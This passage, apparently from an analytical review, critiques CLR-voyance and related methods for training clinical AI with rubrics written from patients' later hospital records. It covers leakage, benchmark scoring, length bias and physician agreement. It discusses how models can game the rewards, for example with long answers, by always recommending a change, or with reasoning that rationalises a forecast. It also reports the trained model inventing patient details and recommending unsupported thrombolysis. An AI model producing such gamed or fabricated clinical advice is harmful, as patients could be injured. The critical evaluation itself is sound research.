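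The forecast can also change the treatment. *Future-as-Label* assumes that outcomes are independent of the model, which is reasonable for an election but not for a patient whose doctor reads the forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically how an accurate model can do harm this way. For example, suppose that half of a group of patients received full treatment, and that 50% of patients died with it and 80% died without it. A calibrated model forecasts a 65% risk of death for the whole group. If the hospital then stops giving full treatment to patients whose forecast risk is above 60%, the group's death rate will rise to 80%, and the deaths will seem to confirm that these patients could not have been helped.

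### The reasoning behind the number

The reward depends only on the predicted probability and whether the event happened. If a model bases a good forecast on a false claim about the patient's kidneys, training reinforces both. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a single result can encourage reasoning that rationalises it.

Turtel and colleagues suggest that their training improved the reasoning too. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of responses, Gemini picked the trained model's response 84% of the time. But Gemini was an unanchored judge, and it may have picked those responses because they were more detailed.

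Jang and colleagues asked two clinicians to rate explanations for 30 patients on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.1's explanations scored higher for correctness than TRIAGE's (4.60 compared with 4.35), but GPT-5.1's forecasts were worse, with an AUPRC of 49.3 compared with 59.0 on the same benchmark. This suggests that a model with more convincing reasoning doesn't always make more accurate forecasts, although the ratings are unreliable because the two clinicians barely agreed on correctness.

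In another test, Jang and colleagues erased the measurements cited in TRIAGE's explanations. This changed its predictions far more than erasing the same number of measurements at random. The result is good evidence that the predictions depend on the cited measurements, but it doesn't establish that the medical argument is sound.

A single probability also leaves out most of what a doctor wants from advice. A model that predicts a 60% risk of kidney failure gets the same reward whether or not it recommends repeating the creatinine test.

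## CLR-voyance: writing a rubric from the patient's later record

CLR-voyance grades written advice, rather than a probability, using the patient's later record. An oracle model reads the record of the whole hospital stay and writes a rubric for one moment in it. A judge then applies the rubric to answers from a policy model that has read only the record before that moment.

### From a hospital stay to a past and a future

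Nagar and colleagues call their dataset CLR-POMDP, after the decision process it imitates. For each admission, they merge the emergency, hospital, intensive care and notes tables of MIMIC-IV into one timeline. Each row of the timeline records an event, such as a blood test result, a dose, a transfer between wards or a radiology report. They drop rows without a timestamp and replace code numbers with plain labels. They then give the policy model the rows without summarizing them, in a prompt of up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words).

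Nagar and colleagues chose the training admissions for variety. An algorithm repeatedly picks the admission that adds the most diagnosis codes, age groups and body sizes not yet covered, and stops when no admission adds any. The test set is a random fifth of the other admissions. The paper describes its size in one place as 7,927 admissions with four questions each, and elsewhere as 7,927 pairs of an admission and a question. The second reading fits the paper's other counts better. On procedural questions, their model and GPT-5 scored differently in 907 cases and tied in about half of all cases, which implies roughly 2,000 questions of that type and about as many admissions.

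The decision point comes from a random draw. If a stay has n events, the past ends after event k, where

k ~ normal distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation n/6, limited to the range 1 to n − 1

In a stay with 1,200 events, about two-thirds of the cuts fall between events 400 and 800. The first and last tenths of the events each contain fewer than 1% of cuts. Drawing many cuts per admission therefore gives thin coverage of the start and end of a stay, although Nagar and colleagues argue that it covers the stay from triage to discharge without anyone having to define its stages.

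The middle event can also be far from the middle of the stay. Suppose a patient spends two days in intensive care, with 400 events a day, and then seven days on a ward, with 40 a day. The middle event is number 540, on the second day. Only about 7% of cuts fall in the week on the ward, when the team decides which drugs to stop and when the patient can go home.

### Removing the diagnosis and choosing the question

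To hide the diagnosis, Nagar and colleagues remove every past event whose source label contains "ICD", the name of the diagnosis coding system. Ramadan (2025) found that models using ICD codes to predict death in hospital reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, and that the most informative codes included "brain death" and "cardiac arrest". Yet 40.2% of the MIMIC studies that predicted outcomes of the same admission had used the codes.

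The filter leaves in HCPCS codes, a second kind of billing code that covers services and procedures. In one published case, these codes point to cardiovascular services, and the question is which heart test to order. The patient's heart drugs give the same hint, so the codes probably made little difference there.

Each cut leads to four questions, one of each type:

| Type | What a good answer contains |
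|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a test that would separate them |
| Treatment | A drug with its dose and duration, supportive care, or a plan for follow-up |
| Procedure | Which scan, biopsy or operation to do and when, or a reason to wait |
| Uncertainty | How to act on incomplete data, such as weighing risks, asking for information or calling for help |

The uncertainty questions are ambiguous on purpose.

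### The oracle model's two stages

In the first stage, the oracle model, Qwen3-32B, reads the past, the future and the question type. It then writes a question, a reference answer with reasoning, and a list of the later events that support the answer, which Nagar and colleagues call the source. They require that the past alone be enough to answer the question and that at least one later event support the answer. They also tell the oracle to avoid lookup questions, such as what the last lactate value was, and to write the answer as if it had never seen the future.

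Turtel and colleagues took the opposite precaution in their forecasting work by withholding the later notes from the model that wrote the questions. That model could write questions about anything that might happen, whereas the CLR-voyance oracle picks a question because the patient's later record contains its answer.

Nagar and colleagues describe only one automatic check at this stage, and it covers format. If the output doesn't fit the required structure, the oracle tries again, up to three times. A correctly formatted output would pass even if its source event had nothing to do with the answer.

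In the second stage, the oracle is given the past, the future, the question and the reference answer, and writes the rubric. Each criterion belongs to one of HealthBench's five axes, and each axis must have at least one. Weights are whole numbers from −10 to +10, excluding 0. The prompt also includes 34 consensus criteria modelled on HealthBench's and a worked example for each of seven themes, which the team updates with physicians' edits. The oracle may use the consensus criteria wherever they apply, so part of a rubric can come from HealthBench rather than from the patient's record.

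A separate call to Qwen3-32B acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. The three roles see different parts of the case:

| | Oracle model | Judge | Policy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before the cut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Writes it | Yes | Yes |
| Events after the cut | All | Only those listed as the source | No |
| Reference answer and reasoning | Writes them | Yes | No |
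| Criteria | Writes them | Yes, without the points | No |

A program adds up the points with the formula given earlier, and the resulting score is the only information from the rubric used to train the policy model. If the program cannot read a rubric, the judge uses six general criteria instead. The one worth the most points is "Correctly identifies the answer with clinical accuracy" (+10). Anything specific to the patient then has to come from the reference answer.

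### Chosen with hindsight, graded without it

The second-stage instructions include "NEVER mention the future timeline in your rubric". The oracle may use the patient's later record to decide what matters, but the criteria must make sense to someone who has read only the earlier record.

The case for this design is that, as Nagar and colleagues write, "almost every plausible action looks reasonable" in clinical care. Without the patient's later record, an oracle would have to reward all sensible suggestions or pick some by habit. If that record shows that the patient's kidneys got worse the next day, the oracle can give more weight to suggestions about the kidneys.

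Suppose the oracle reads that the team lowered the vancomycin patient's dose to 750 mg on day 3 and that creatinine was back to 1.0 by day 9. It could write any of these criteria:

| Possible criterion | Can the judge grade it? | Could a good doctor on day 3 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a lower dose or a longer interval because creatinine is rising | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends 750 mg every 12 hours | Yes | Perhaps, but other doses would be as reasonable |
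| States that creatinine will return to 1.0 by day 9 | Yes | Only by guessing |

The criterion about day 9 breaks the rule, and the one about lowering the dose is the kind the rule is meant to produce. The criterion about 750 mg is difficult because the number comes from what the team did later, even though the criterion doesn't mention the future and the judge can grade it by reading the answer. A model that recommended 1,000 mg once a day would lose the points even if that dose were just as good.

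Nagar and colleagues argue that their rubrics remain "past-verifiable" because the judge can evaluate every criterion from the patient's earlier record and the answer. This shows that the criteria can be graded, but to rule out hindsight leakage, they would need to show that a doctor could have met the criteria at the time. They acknowledge that a few criteria did quote later events.

The question can also contain hindsight, and the policy model sees the question. If the oracle generates a question about whether vancomycin needs a new dose because of kidney function, the model learns which information matters. On a ward, nobody gives the doctor that hint, and much of the doctor's skill lies in noticing the creatinine among several hundred other entries.

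The question's wording may even give away the answer. A changed dose leaves a clear entry in the record, while an unchanged one often leaves nothing new, so the oracle is likely to ask more often about doses that the team changed. A model could then score well by always recommending a change. Researchers could test for this by giving the policy model the question without the chart and measuring how much its score falls. Nagar and colleagues don't report such a test.

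### A patient under observation

One published case shows what a complete rubric looks like. A patient came to the emergency department and stayed for about 38 hours, partly under observation. The record lists haloperidol, lorazepam and diphenhydramine, which doctors often give for agitation, and thiamine, folic acid and multivitamins, which they often give to heavy drinkers. The question is how to find the correct diagnosis about 1.7 hours into observation.

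The oracle's reference answer, which is based on the patient's discharge, recommends a focused assessment, targeted tests, monitoring, and a note explaining why the patient doesn't need a hospital bed. The policy model's answer is more specific. It suggests agitation, psychosis or seizures as reasons for the sedatives, and Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a lack of thiamine, as a reason for the vitamins. It recommends a toxicology screen and a standard protocol for alcohol withdrawal.

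The rubric, in shortened form:

| Criterion | Axis | Points | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the admission for observation | Context awareness | +7 | Yes |
| Explains the actions clearly and concisely | Communication quality | +8 | Yes |
| Includes several steps for diagnosis and documentation | Completeness | +6 | Yes |
| Identifies the need for tests from the first symptoms and vital signs | Accuracy | +7 | Yes |
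| Bases its reasoning only on the past timeline | Instruction following | +5 | Yes |
| Notes the unusually long emergency stay and what it implies | Context awareness | +6 | No |
| Uses suitable clinical terms | Communication quality | +7 | Yes |
| Addresses both diagnosis and documentation | Completeness | +5 | Yes |
| Refers to the pattern of medication | Context awareness | +6 | Yes |
| Organises the recommendations in numbered points | Communication quality | +5 | Yes |

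The answer earned 56 of 62 points, or 0.90. Communication and instruction following account for 25 of the 62 points, and accuracy for 7. The criterion worth the most points is clear and concise explanation.

Very little in this rubric depends on the patient. An answer can meet the first criterion by repeating a fact from the question. The policy model can hardly fail the requirement to base its reasoning on the past, because it has no access to anything after the cut. Two criteria, worth 11 points together, cover nearly the same thing. An answer that recommended tests and documentation in clear numbered points but mentioned no drugs would miss only the criteria about medication and length of stay, and would score 50/62, or 0.81.

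The most perceptive part of the answer, which connected the sedatives and vitamins to possible alcohol withdrawal, was worth 6 points. An answer that drew the wrong conclusion from the same drugs could also have earned those points, because the criterion only requires the answer to mention them. According to the instructions, penalties are particularly important in clinical settings, but this rubric has none, so a dangerous suggestion would not have lowered the score.

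None of the ten criteria names a later event, but the one the answer missed may depend on what happened later. Nagar and colleagues say the rubric was designed to catch this miss, because 38 hours in an emergency department is a warning sign. But the 38 hours seem to run up to the discharge. Counting back from the discharge at 7:20 a.m. on 23 February gives a plausible arrival time of about 5:20 p.m. on 21 February, six hours before the recorded admission for observation.

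A doctor in the middle of that stay could not have known how long it would last. The policy model might have had that information, because MIMIC-IV stores an emergency stay as a single row with both an arrival and a departure time. If the timeline places that row at the arrival and copies it whole, the departure time leaks into the past. If the row was not visible, the criterion may have required information the policy model didn't have. The criterion is fair only if the stay was already unusually long at the cut, and the published case doesn't give the time of the cut.

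### How much the future contributed

An oracle given only the patient's earlier record could have written nearly all of this rubric. The discharge supports one part of the reference answer, that the patient didn't need a hospital bed, but it cannot confirm that a focused assessment or targeted tests were the right way to reach a diagnosis.

This is only one case, and other rubrics in the dataset may depend more on the later record. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes, could measure this by withholding the later record from the oracle. Nagar and colleagues don't report one. Their ablations compare training by imitation with GRPO, and compare several ways of merging the trained model with its original version.

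CLR-voyance offers indirect evidence that grounding the rubric in the patient's later record helps. Its model's advantage over GPT-5 is largest on the axes that grade clinical content, which the paper attributes to criteria based on what happened later. But GRPO with any rubric that rewarded completeness would push a model toward more complete answers, so the pattern fits the paper's explanation without favouring it over this simpler one.

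A direct test would keep the patients and questions the same and have the oracle write each rubric twice, once with the patient's later record and once without it. The second version would also need a new reference answer, since the original contains information from the later record. The researchers would then train one policy model on each set of rubrics and ask physicians to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. An easier first step would be to show physicians both rubrics for the same patient. If they couldn't tell which rubric was based on the later record, there would be little reason to expect different results from training.

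The closest evidence comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who found that criteria led to a better model when they came with a reference answer. It is not yet known whether a later hospital record helps as much.

### The team's next action as the reference

Nagar and colleagues describe their reward as "anchored in true causal outcomes". Elsewhere in the paper they make the more modest claim that it is anchored in the actions the care team took afterward, which fits the published cases.

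In one of them, a patient is under observation on a cardiology ward. The past includes prescriptions for nitroglycerin, aspirin and clopidogrel, drugs for narrowed or blocked heart arteries. The question is which procedure or test would help monitor for heart complications. The reference answer is an electrocardiogram and a test for troponin T, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The source for this answer is a troponin test done the next morning.

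The source shows that somebody ordered the test. A high result would suggest damage to the heart and a normal one would be reassuring, but the reference answer is the same either way. No listed event supports the electrocardiogram. The rule allows this because it requires only one supporting event, and the oracle can fill in the rest from general knowledge. In another case, about a woman on a labour ward, the source is a set of prescriptions recorded the next morning.

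Most doctors would suggest a troponin test for a patient on those three drugs, so the later record mainly confirms the obvious. The record would be a more useful anchor where reasonable doctors disagree, but the team's choice is weak evidence in those cases because it shows only which reasonable option one team picked.

Still, there is good reason to trust the team, since the doctors saw the patient. If they ordered an urgent scan because the patient's abdomen was rigid, their order reflects information that no judge could get from the laboratory values. But the policy model can't get it either, because without progress notes, the examination that prompted the scan may not appear in the earlier part of the record. A criterion that rewards the scan would then require the model to guess what the doctor found.

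The rule that a later event must support the answer also favours acting over waiting, because a record leaves out the tests that doctors decided against. Nagar and colleagues list watchful waiting among the possible answers to procedural questions, but a decision to wait often leaves no entry for the oracle to cite. The discharge in the emergency case is an exception, since it shows that the team did not admit the patient. If such exceptions are rare, training on these rubrics will teach a model to recommend more tests and treatments than patients need.

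### Only the successful stays

CLR-voyance uses health outcomes mainly to filter cases. Nagar and colleagues exclude every admission after which the patient died or returned to hospital within two years, because they want the later record to be "a high-fidelity care trajectory rather than a record of downstream harm". They told the physicians who reviewed the cases to treat it as a record of the actions that ensured a successful discharge.

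That reason makes sense for a dataset that uses care actions as the reference. If the vancomycin patient had died of kidney failure after the team raised the dose, an oracle that treated the team's action as correct would write a rubric that rewards the increase. Leaving out such cases prevents the worst of these errors.

As a test of whether individual decisions were right, though, the filter is weak, because most patients recover from poor decisions and some do badly after good ones. Suppose that 20% of decisions are poor, that patients die or return after 10% of the good decisions, and that they do so after 20% of the poor ones. Among the patients who remain, the share of poor decisions is

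(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 18%

The filter removed 12% of the patients but hardly changed the quality of the decisions. The oracle would treat the remaining poor decisions as correct.

The filter removes the clearest evidence that care can fail. A patient who went home too early and came back three days later could have led the oracle to penalise early discharge. Without such patients, the oracle has to base penalties on smaller complications within successful stays or on its general knowledge, which doesn't depend on the later record.

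The filter also changes which patients the dataset represents. It removes many people with heart failure or advanced cancer, because they often return to hospital within two years, and they are among the patients for whom doctors most often need advice. The size of the test set suggests heavy selection overall. If the test set contains the full random fifth, the pool it came from had at most about 40,000 admissions, out of more than half a million in MIMIC-IV.

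The database cannot fully support the two-year rule either. Because MIMIC leaves out deaths more than a year after discharge, a patient who died at home 18 months later would count as a success. A patient who returned to a different hospital would also count as a success, because MIMIC-IV covers only one medical center.

### Whether discharge notes can reach the past

Nagar and colleagues list "discharge notes" among the policy model's inputs when they summarize their published cases. If the past portion of a patient's record includes a discharge summary, the model might find the answer there, which would defeat the purpose of splitting the record.

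The phrase may be a loose list of the tables that went into the timeline. Discharge summaries are one of those tables, and in most stays they should come at the end, in the hidden part after the cut. But the filter for diagnosis codes doesn't apply to notes, and Nagar and colleagues describe no other rule that removes discharge summaries from the past, so whether one ends up there depends on its timestamp.

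Each summary in MIMIC-IV has a chart time and a storage time. According to *discharge*, MIMIC's documentation page for these notes, the chart time is "not necessarily when the note was fully written", while the storage time is usually when the author completed and signed it. Sorting by storage time would therefore be safe in most cases, but sorting by chart time might not be. Nagar and colleagues don't specify which they used.

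The older MIMIC-III shows how this could go wrong. According to MIMIC's *The noteevents table*, its discharge summaries have only a date, which the database stores as midnight at the start of that day. A summary from the day of discharge would therefore sort before everything else that happened that day. If MIMIC-IV's chart times follow the same convention, the risk depends on the length of the stay. These figures assume that events are evenly spread and that the summary carries the date of discharge:

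| Stay | Position of the summary in the timeline | Cuts that leave it in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Noon to noon, nine days | After 94% of the events | 0.4% |
| Noon to noon, two days | After 75% of the events | 7% |
| Arrival and discharge on the same day | Before all other events | 100% |

Long stays would be almost unaffected, but the prompt for a short observation visit could begin with that visit's own summary. The published cases show no sign of this, since their descriptions of the past mention drugs, laboratory values and transfers, and none quotes a summary.

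Laboratory results could leak in a less obvious way, through the early timestamps that also affected the AI Clinician's data. If the record were cut after a blood sample was taken but before its result came back, the policy model would see a creatinine value that the team was still waiting for. Komorowski and colleagues checked for this problem by shifting the slow tests later, and the same check would work here.

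Searching the visible pasts for discharge summaries would be even easier. Nagar and colleagues cannot release their dataset, but they report that an outside researcher rebuilt the whole pipeline from their description in less than a day, so anyone with access to MIMIC-IV could run the search. If it found summaries, the comparison between models might still hold, because every model read the same pasts. But the absolute scores would be too high, and the training would have rewarded the policy model for finding the answer in the text.

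## CLR-voyance: benchmark scores and physicians' judgments

The main trained model, CLR-voyance-8B, scored 84.9% on the project's own test, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. When physicians compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, two surgeons mostly preferred CLR-voyance-8B, but two family doctors were split.

### Training Qwen3-8B

Nagar and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, and trained separate copies in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the oracle's reasoning and reference answers. In GRPO, it writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer receives its rubric score plus up to 2 points for correct formatting. If all eight answers have the right format, the formatting points cancel out and only the rubric score affects the advantages.

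The researchers then merged the GRPO model with the original, hoping to preserve general abilities that training can weaken. The merge uses no new data. It subtracts the original weights from the trained ones, keeps about the largest 15% of the changes in each row of a weight matrix, and adds those to the original weights.

| Axis (scores in %) | Qwen3-8B | After SFT | After GRPO | After GRPO and merging | GPT-5 |
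|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6 | 42.1 | 69.2 | 80.7 | 69.7 |
| Completeness | 58.7 | 17.8 | 67.9 | 80.9 | 59.6 |
| Context awareness | 77.0 | 51.1 | 80.3 | 86.2 | 82.1 |
| Communication quality | 91.6 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| Instruction following | 88.2 | 74.2 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| All | 75.3 | 52.4 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 77.8 |

SFT made the model much worse. Nagar and colleagues attribute this to the reference answers, which are short and mention one later care action each, while the rubric also gives points for many other things. Some SFT answers also broke off before reaching a conclusion. If their explanation is right, the action confirmed by the patient's later record earns only a small part of the benchmark's points, and a model that learns to name only that action scores badly.

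GRPO raised the score by only 2.7 points, and merging added another 7. Nagar and colleagues attribute much of the second gain to restoring the original model's weights, which they say brings back its vocabulary for drugs and parts of the body. That can't be the whole explanation, because restoring all the weights would give back Qwen3-8B, which scores 66.6% on accuracy, and the merged model scores more than 11 points higher on accuracy than either of the models it combines.

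Another possibility is that merging strengthened the effect of GRPO. Nagar and colleagues also tried a related method in which they enlarged the surviving changes to make up for the ones they dropped, but they don't say whether they did this in the final recipe. If they did, keeping 15% of the changes would mean multiplying each by almost seven, which would push the model much further in the direction GRPO had started. Comparing answer lengths before and after merging would be a simple check, but the paper gives lengths only for the final model and GPT-5.

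The gain from merging is at least stable on this model, since four variants of the step scored between 84.3% and 84.9%.

### MedGemma-4B and outside tests

The same training had a different effect on MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. Its score rose from 27.0% to 52.9% with SFT and to 63.4% with GRPO. Much of the SFT gain came from learning to answer in the expected form, with communication quality rising from 47% to 84%. Merging raised accuracy by 7.5 points and completeness by 11.3 but lowered communication quality by 16.2, which left the total score unchanged. The large gain from merging Qwen3-8B may therefore not carry over to other models.

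Nagar and colleagues also ran the merged models on tests that other groups had written:

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen3-8B | CLR-voyance-8B | MedGemma-4B | CLR-voyance-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench: medical calculations | 41.5 | 46.0 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| MedMCQA: multiple-choice questions | 66.0 | 67.0 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| DDXPlus: naming the diagnosis | 43.5 | 48.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Mimic-Instr: instructions about MIMIC-IV records | 54.5 | 58.9 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
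| HealthBench | 36.4 | 41.5 | 25.6 | 32.8 |

The CLR-voyance paper states that its method improves both models on every benchmark in the main table, but the smaller model lost 10 points on DDXPlus. The paper also highlights that CLR-voyance-8B beat GPT-5 on DDXPlus, by 48.5% to 46.2%. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this difference is too small to count as a lead. On MedMCQA, GPT-5 scored 88.9%, almost 22 points ahead of CLR-voyance-8B.

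The HealthBench result is the most useful of these because physicians wrote its criteria independently of CLR-voyance. The two models gained 5 and 7 points on it. Longer answers may account for some of those gains, as they can on CLR-voyance's own test.

### What 84.9% measures

Qwen3-32B was both oracle and judge, in training and in testing. Although CLR-voyance-8B was tested on new patients, part of its gain may therefore come from learning Qwen3-32B's tendencies, as with GPT-4o-mini in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

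The examiner and the student also come from the same family of models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this can bias scores even when a judge only applies HealthBench criteria. Judges from Google's Gemma family tended to overrate other Gemma models, and Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Meta's Llama models showed no strong bias of this kind, so the study doesn't establish whether Qwen3-32B has one. But untrained Qwen3-8B scored within 3 points of GPT-5 on the CLR-voyance test and almost 9 points above MedGemma-27B, which is more than three times its size. This could be because the test rewards Qwen's habits or because Qwen3-8B is good at the task.

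The 84.9% is also hard to reconcile with the scores for each question type:

| Question type (scores in %) | CLR-voyance-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 78.2 | 70.5 |
| Procedure | 75.0 | 67.0 |
| Treatment | 72.4 | 65.9 |
| Diagnosis | 66.9 | 64.2 |
| Plain average of the four | 73.1 | 66.9 |
| Published total | 84.9 | 77.8 |

An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so the total must come from a different calculation. Nagar and colleagues say they pooled the points in their comparison of training methods, dividing the total points earned on all questions by the total available. If one answer earns 54 of 60 points and another earns 10 of 20, pooling gives 64/80, or 80%, whereas averaging the two percentages gives 70%.

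Pooling alone probably doesn't explain a 12-point gap. CLR-voyance-8B met 73.6% of the positive criteria. If that figure covers the same questions, the model could have earned 84.9% of the points only if the criteria it met were worth about twice as much, on average, as those it missed. In the published emergency case, met and missed criteria were both worth about 6 points.

For both models, the plain average is 86% of the published total. Nagar and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that about one question in seven counted as zero for every model in the plain average but was left out of the published total, perhaps because a program could not read the judge's verdicts. CLR-voyance-8B leads by 6 or 7 points either way, but 84.9% may overstate how much of a rubric a typical answer satisfies.

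Length could account for part of CLR-voyance-8B's lead over GPT-5. Its answers averaged about 8,300 characters, while GPT-5's averaged about 3,000. An answer loses points for an extra suggestion only if the suggestion meets a negative criterion, and fewer than 3% of the criteria in the rubrics that physicians later reviewed were negative. CLR-voyance-8B's largest lead, 21 points, was on completeness, where extra text helps most.

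CLR-voyance-8B's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-5's, which Nagar and colleagues interpret as thorough coverage of clinical steps rather than padding. Thoroughness and padding are hard to separate, because an answer that lists eight possible tests is more likely to include the one in the rubric, whether or not the patient needs the other seven. Model judges also tend to score longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same judge and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher on one dataset and up to 3 places higher on another.

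### Blind comparisons by four physicians

A senior and a junior orthopaedic surgeon compared answers about patients whose records contained words such as "spine", and a senior and a junior family doctor did the same for patients whose records contained words such as "obesity". They saw two unlabelled answers in random order and chose the better one or called a tie. The paper's description of the software says they could also see the patient's later record and the oracle's reference answer, but another passage says they saw only the earlier record.

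| CLR-voyance-8B compared with | Preferred on spine cases (95% interval) | Preferred on obesity cases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% (78–91) | 48.0% (41–55) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, an open medical model | 94.2% (88–97) | 82.2% (76–87) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.5% (82–94) | 62.7% (56–69) |

The result against Qwen3-8B is the best evidence that the training changed something physicians notice, since both groups preferred the trained version. The intervals account for the number of verdicts but not the number of doctors. Two other surgeons might have had different preferences, and having these two judge more cases would not reveal that.

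The two surgeons chose the same winner in 78.2% of the comparisons they both judged, but their kappa was only 0.03 because both usually picked CLR-voyance-8B. The family doctors agreed in 47.4% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.05.

The two family doctors probably had opposite general preferences, so their 48.0% may not mean that the models are equally good. Both doctors judged 97 comparisons with GPT-5, and they chose opposite winners in 69 of them, whereas random choices would differ only about half the time. If each doctor chose without regard to the case, one would have to favour CLR-voyance-8B about 80% of the time and the other about 13% to produce these numbers. They chose the same winner in 27 comparisons, and GPT-5 won 17 of those.

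The physicians' comments fit this reading. One family doctor wanted the answer at the start and objected that the main point often came after several paragraphs. The doctor also thought it unwise to order every possible test when resources are limited. One of the surgeons praised the exhaustive lists because "missing something is medical negligence". These preferences are reasonable for different kinds of work, but averaging them into a single win rate hides the difference.

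### Seconds to decide

The published decision times make it doubtful that the physicians read the answers closely. The surgeons' median times were 13 and 18 seconds per comparison, and the family doctors' were 55 and 36 seconds. An 8,300-character answer is roughly 1,300 words and takes about five minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

The physicians saw three comparisons in a row for each case, so by the second and third they may already have known CLR-voyance-8B's answer, but each time they still had a new answer from another model to read. At these speeds, a doctor can see an answer's length and layout and perhaps check for one or two expected items, but is unlikely to notice a wrong dose several paragraphs in.

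So it's unsurprising that the longer answer usually won. Nagar and colleagues report two sets of figures. When both physicians chose the same winner, it was the longer answer 98.7% of the time on spine cases and 77.9% on obesity cases. The other figures, 88.9% and 64.3%, seem to cover every verdict that wasn't a tie. The 64.3% is also exactly the average of CLR-voyance-8B's three win rates on obesity cases, as it would be if its answer was nearly always the longer one.

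If so, the study can't separate a preference for CLR-voyance-8B from a preference for long answers. Nagar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and state that their model keeps its lead after a correction for length, except against GPT-5 on obesity cases, but they don't publish the corrected win rates. There is little data for such a correction anyway, because on the spine cases where both surgeons agreed, the longer answer won every comparison with GPT-5. The researchers could instead repeat the study with GPT-5 asked for answers of 8,000 characters, or CLR-voyance-8B for answers of 3,000.

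*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to written patient cases, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and that a stronger preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria most relevant to safety.

### The judge compared with the physicians

In a separate task, the same physicians reviewed the oracle's rubrics and then used them to grade CLR-voyance-8B's answers, producing about 2,500 verdicts across 101 patients. Qwen3-32B, the judge used in training and testing, gave the same verdict as the physicians 76.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

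Nagar and colleagues call this "substantial agreement" and cite the Landis–Koch scale, a common set of labels for kappa. On that scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, and substantial agreement starts at 0.61. Always answering "met" would also give almost as high a percentage, because the physicians judged that the answers met roughly 72% of the criteria.

Agreement varied with the kind of criterion:

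| Axis | Kappa between judge and physicians |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.53 |
| Completeness | 0.46 |
| Instruction following | 0.39 |
| Context awareness | 0.37 |
| Communication quality | 0.24 |

The judge did best on accuracy, which matters most for the patient, and worst on communication, where the physicians' own preferences differed. A larger judge would not have helped much, because GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and MedGemma-27B all had a kappa between 0.41 and 0.42. Showing the judge five examples of physicians' verdicts also made almost no difference.

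The physicians agreed much more when they graded criteria, with a kappa of 0.75 for the surgeons and 0.66 for the family doctors, than when they chose winners. This is a point in favour of rubrics, since two doctors who disagree about whether a long answer is better than a short one can still agree on whether an answer mentions the patient's blood thinner.

For a whole answer, the judge's score differed from the physicians' by 0.16 on average, and the correlation between the two was 0.48. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over thousands of test questions. They matter more in training, where GRPO compares only eight answers at a time and the true differences between those answers may be smaller than 0.16. Errors that favour a particular style don't cancel out in testing or training.

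The surgeons strongly preferred CLR-voyance-8B, but they judged that its answers met only 55.6% of the accuracy criteria, compared with 91.3% of the communication criteria. The family doctors gave it 75.8% for accuracy and 67.0% for communication. The difference in accuracy scores between the two groups may come partly from criteria that the surgeons considered unsuitable, if the published count includes them. Even so, the surgeons' preference is poor evidence that the medical content was right.

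### Does GPT-5 favour its own answers?

Five language models chose between the same pairs of answers. In the spine cases where both surgeons had preferred CLR-voyance-8B, GPT-5 always chose its own answer, which Nagar and colleagues call a 100% self-preference rate. It did not always do so in other cases.

The other judges' choices weaken that interpretation. The percentages fit 22 comparisons, in which the judges sided with the surgeons this often:

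| Judge | Chose CLR-voyance-8B's answer |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9 of 22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3 of 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 of 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 of 22 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 22 |

Qwen3-32B chose GPT-5's answer 20 times, though it has no obvious reason to favour an OpenAI model over a relative of its own. GPT-5 may be biased toward its own answers, but the difference between 0 and 2 out of 22 is too small to show it. Most of the disagreement is between the surgeons and language models in general. On obesity cases, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B each matched the physicians' shared choice 72% of the time.

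Qwen3-32B's choices also raise a question about the benchmark. It put CLR-voyance-8B 7 points ahead of GPT-5 when it graded answers against its own rubrics, but nearly always preferred GPT-5 when it compared whole answers on these spine cases. The surgeons favored CLR-voyance-8B in the same comparisons, after spending a median of 13 to 18 seconds on each pair. Nobody has established which of these judgments best reflects the quality of the advice. Physicians would need enough time to check each recommendation against the chart to settle this.

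### Invented patients and missed prescriptions

The physicians could explain their grades in writing, and some of the 387 comments describe serious errors. In 14 cases, CLR-voyance-8B's answer described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack, but in the examples Nagar and colleagues give, the patient was a woman of 70 or 74. Other answers invented blood gas values that reversed the diagnosis, or attributed bleeding to a drug the patient had never received. Altogether, 37 comments reported fabricated content.

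Another 27 comments described answers that inferred a heart attack or similar emergency without support in the record, sometimes recommending aggressive treatment such as thrombolysis. Thrombolysis dissolves blood clots and can cause fatal bleeding, so recommending it for a heart attack that never happened could kill the patient.

Answers also overlooked drugs that patients were already taking. One omitted a patient's aspirin and clopidogrel, which both make bleeding more likely, and listed different drugs instead. A doctor who relied on such an answer could add a third drug with the same effect. The answers met only 15% of the criteria attached to comments about existing prescriptions or interactions. They also tended not to account for advanced age, and one gave a 91-year-old's age as 45.

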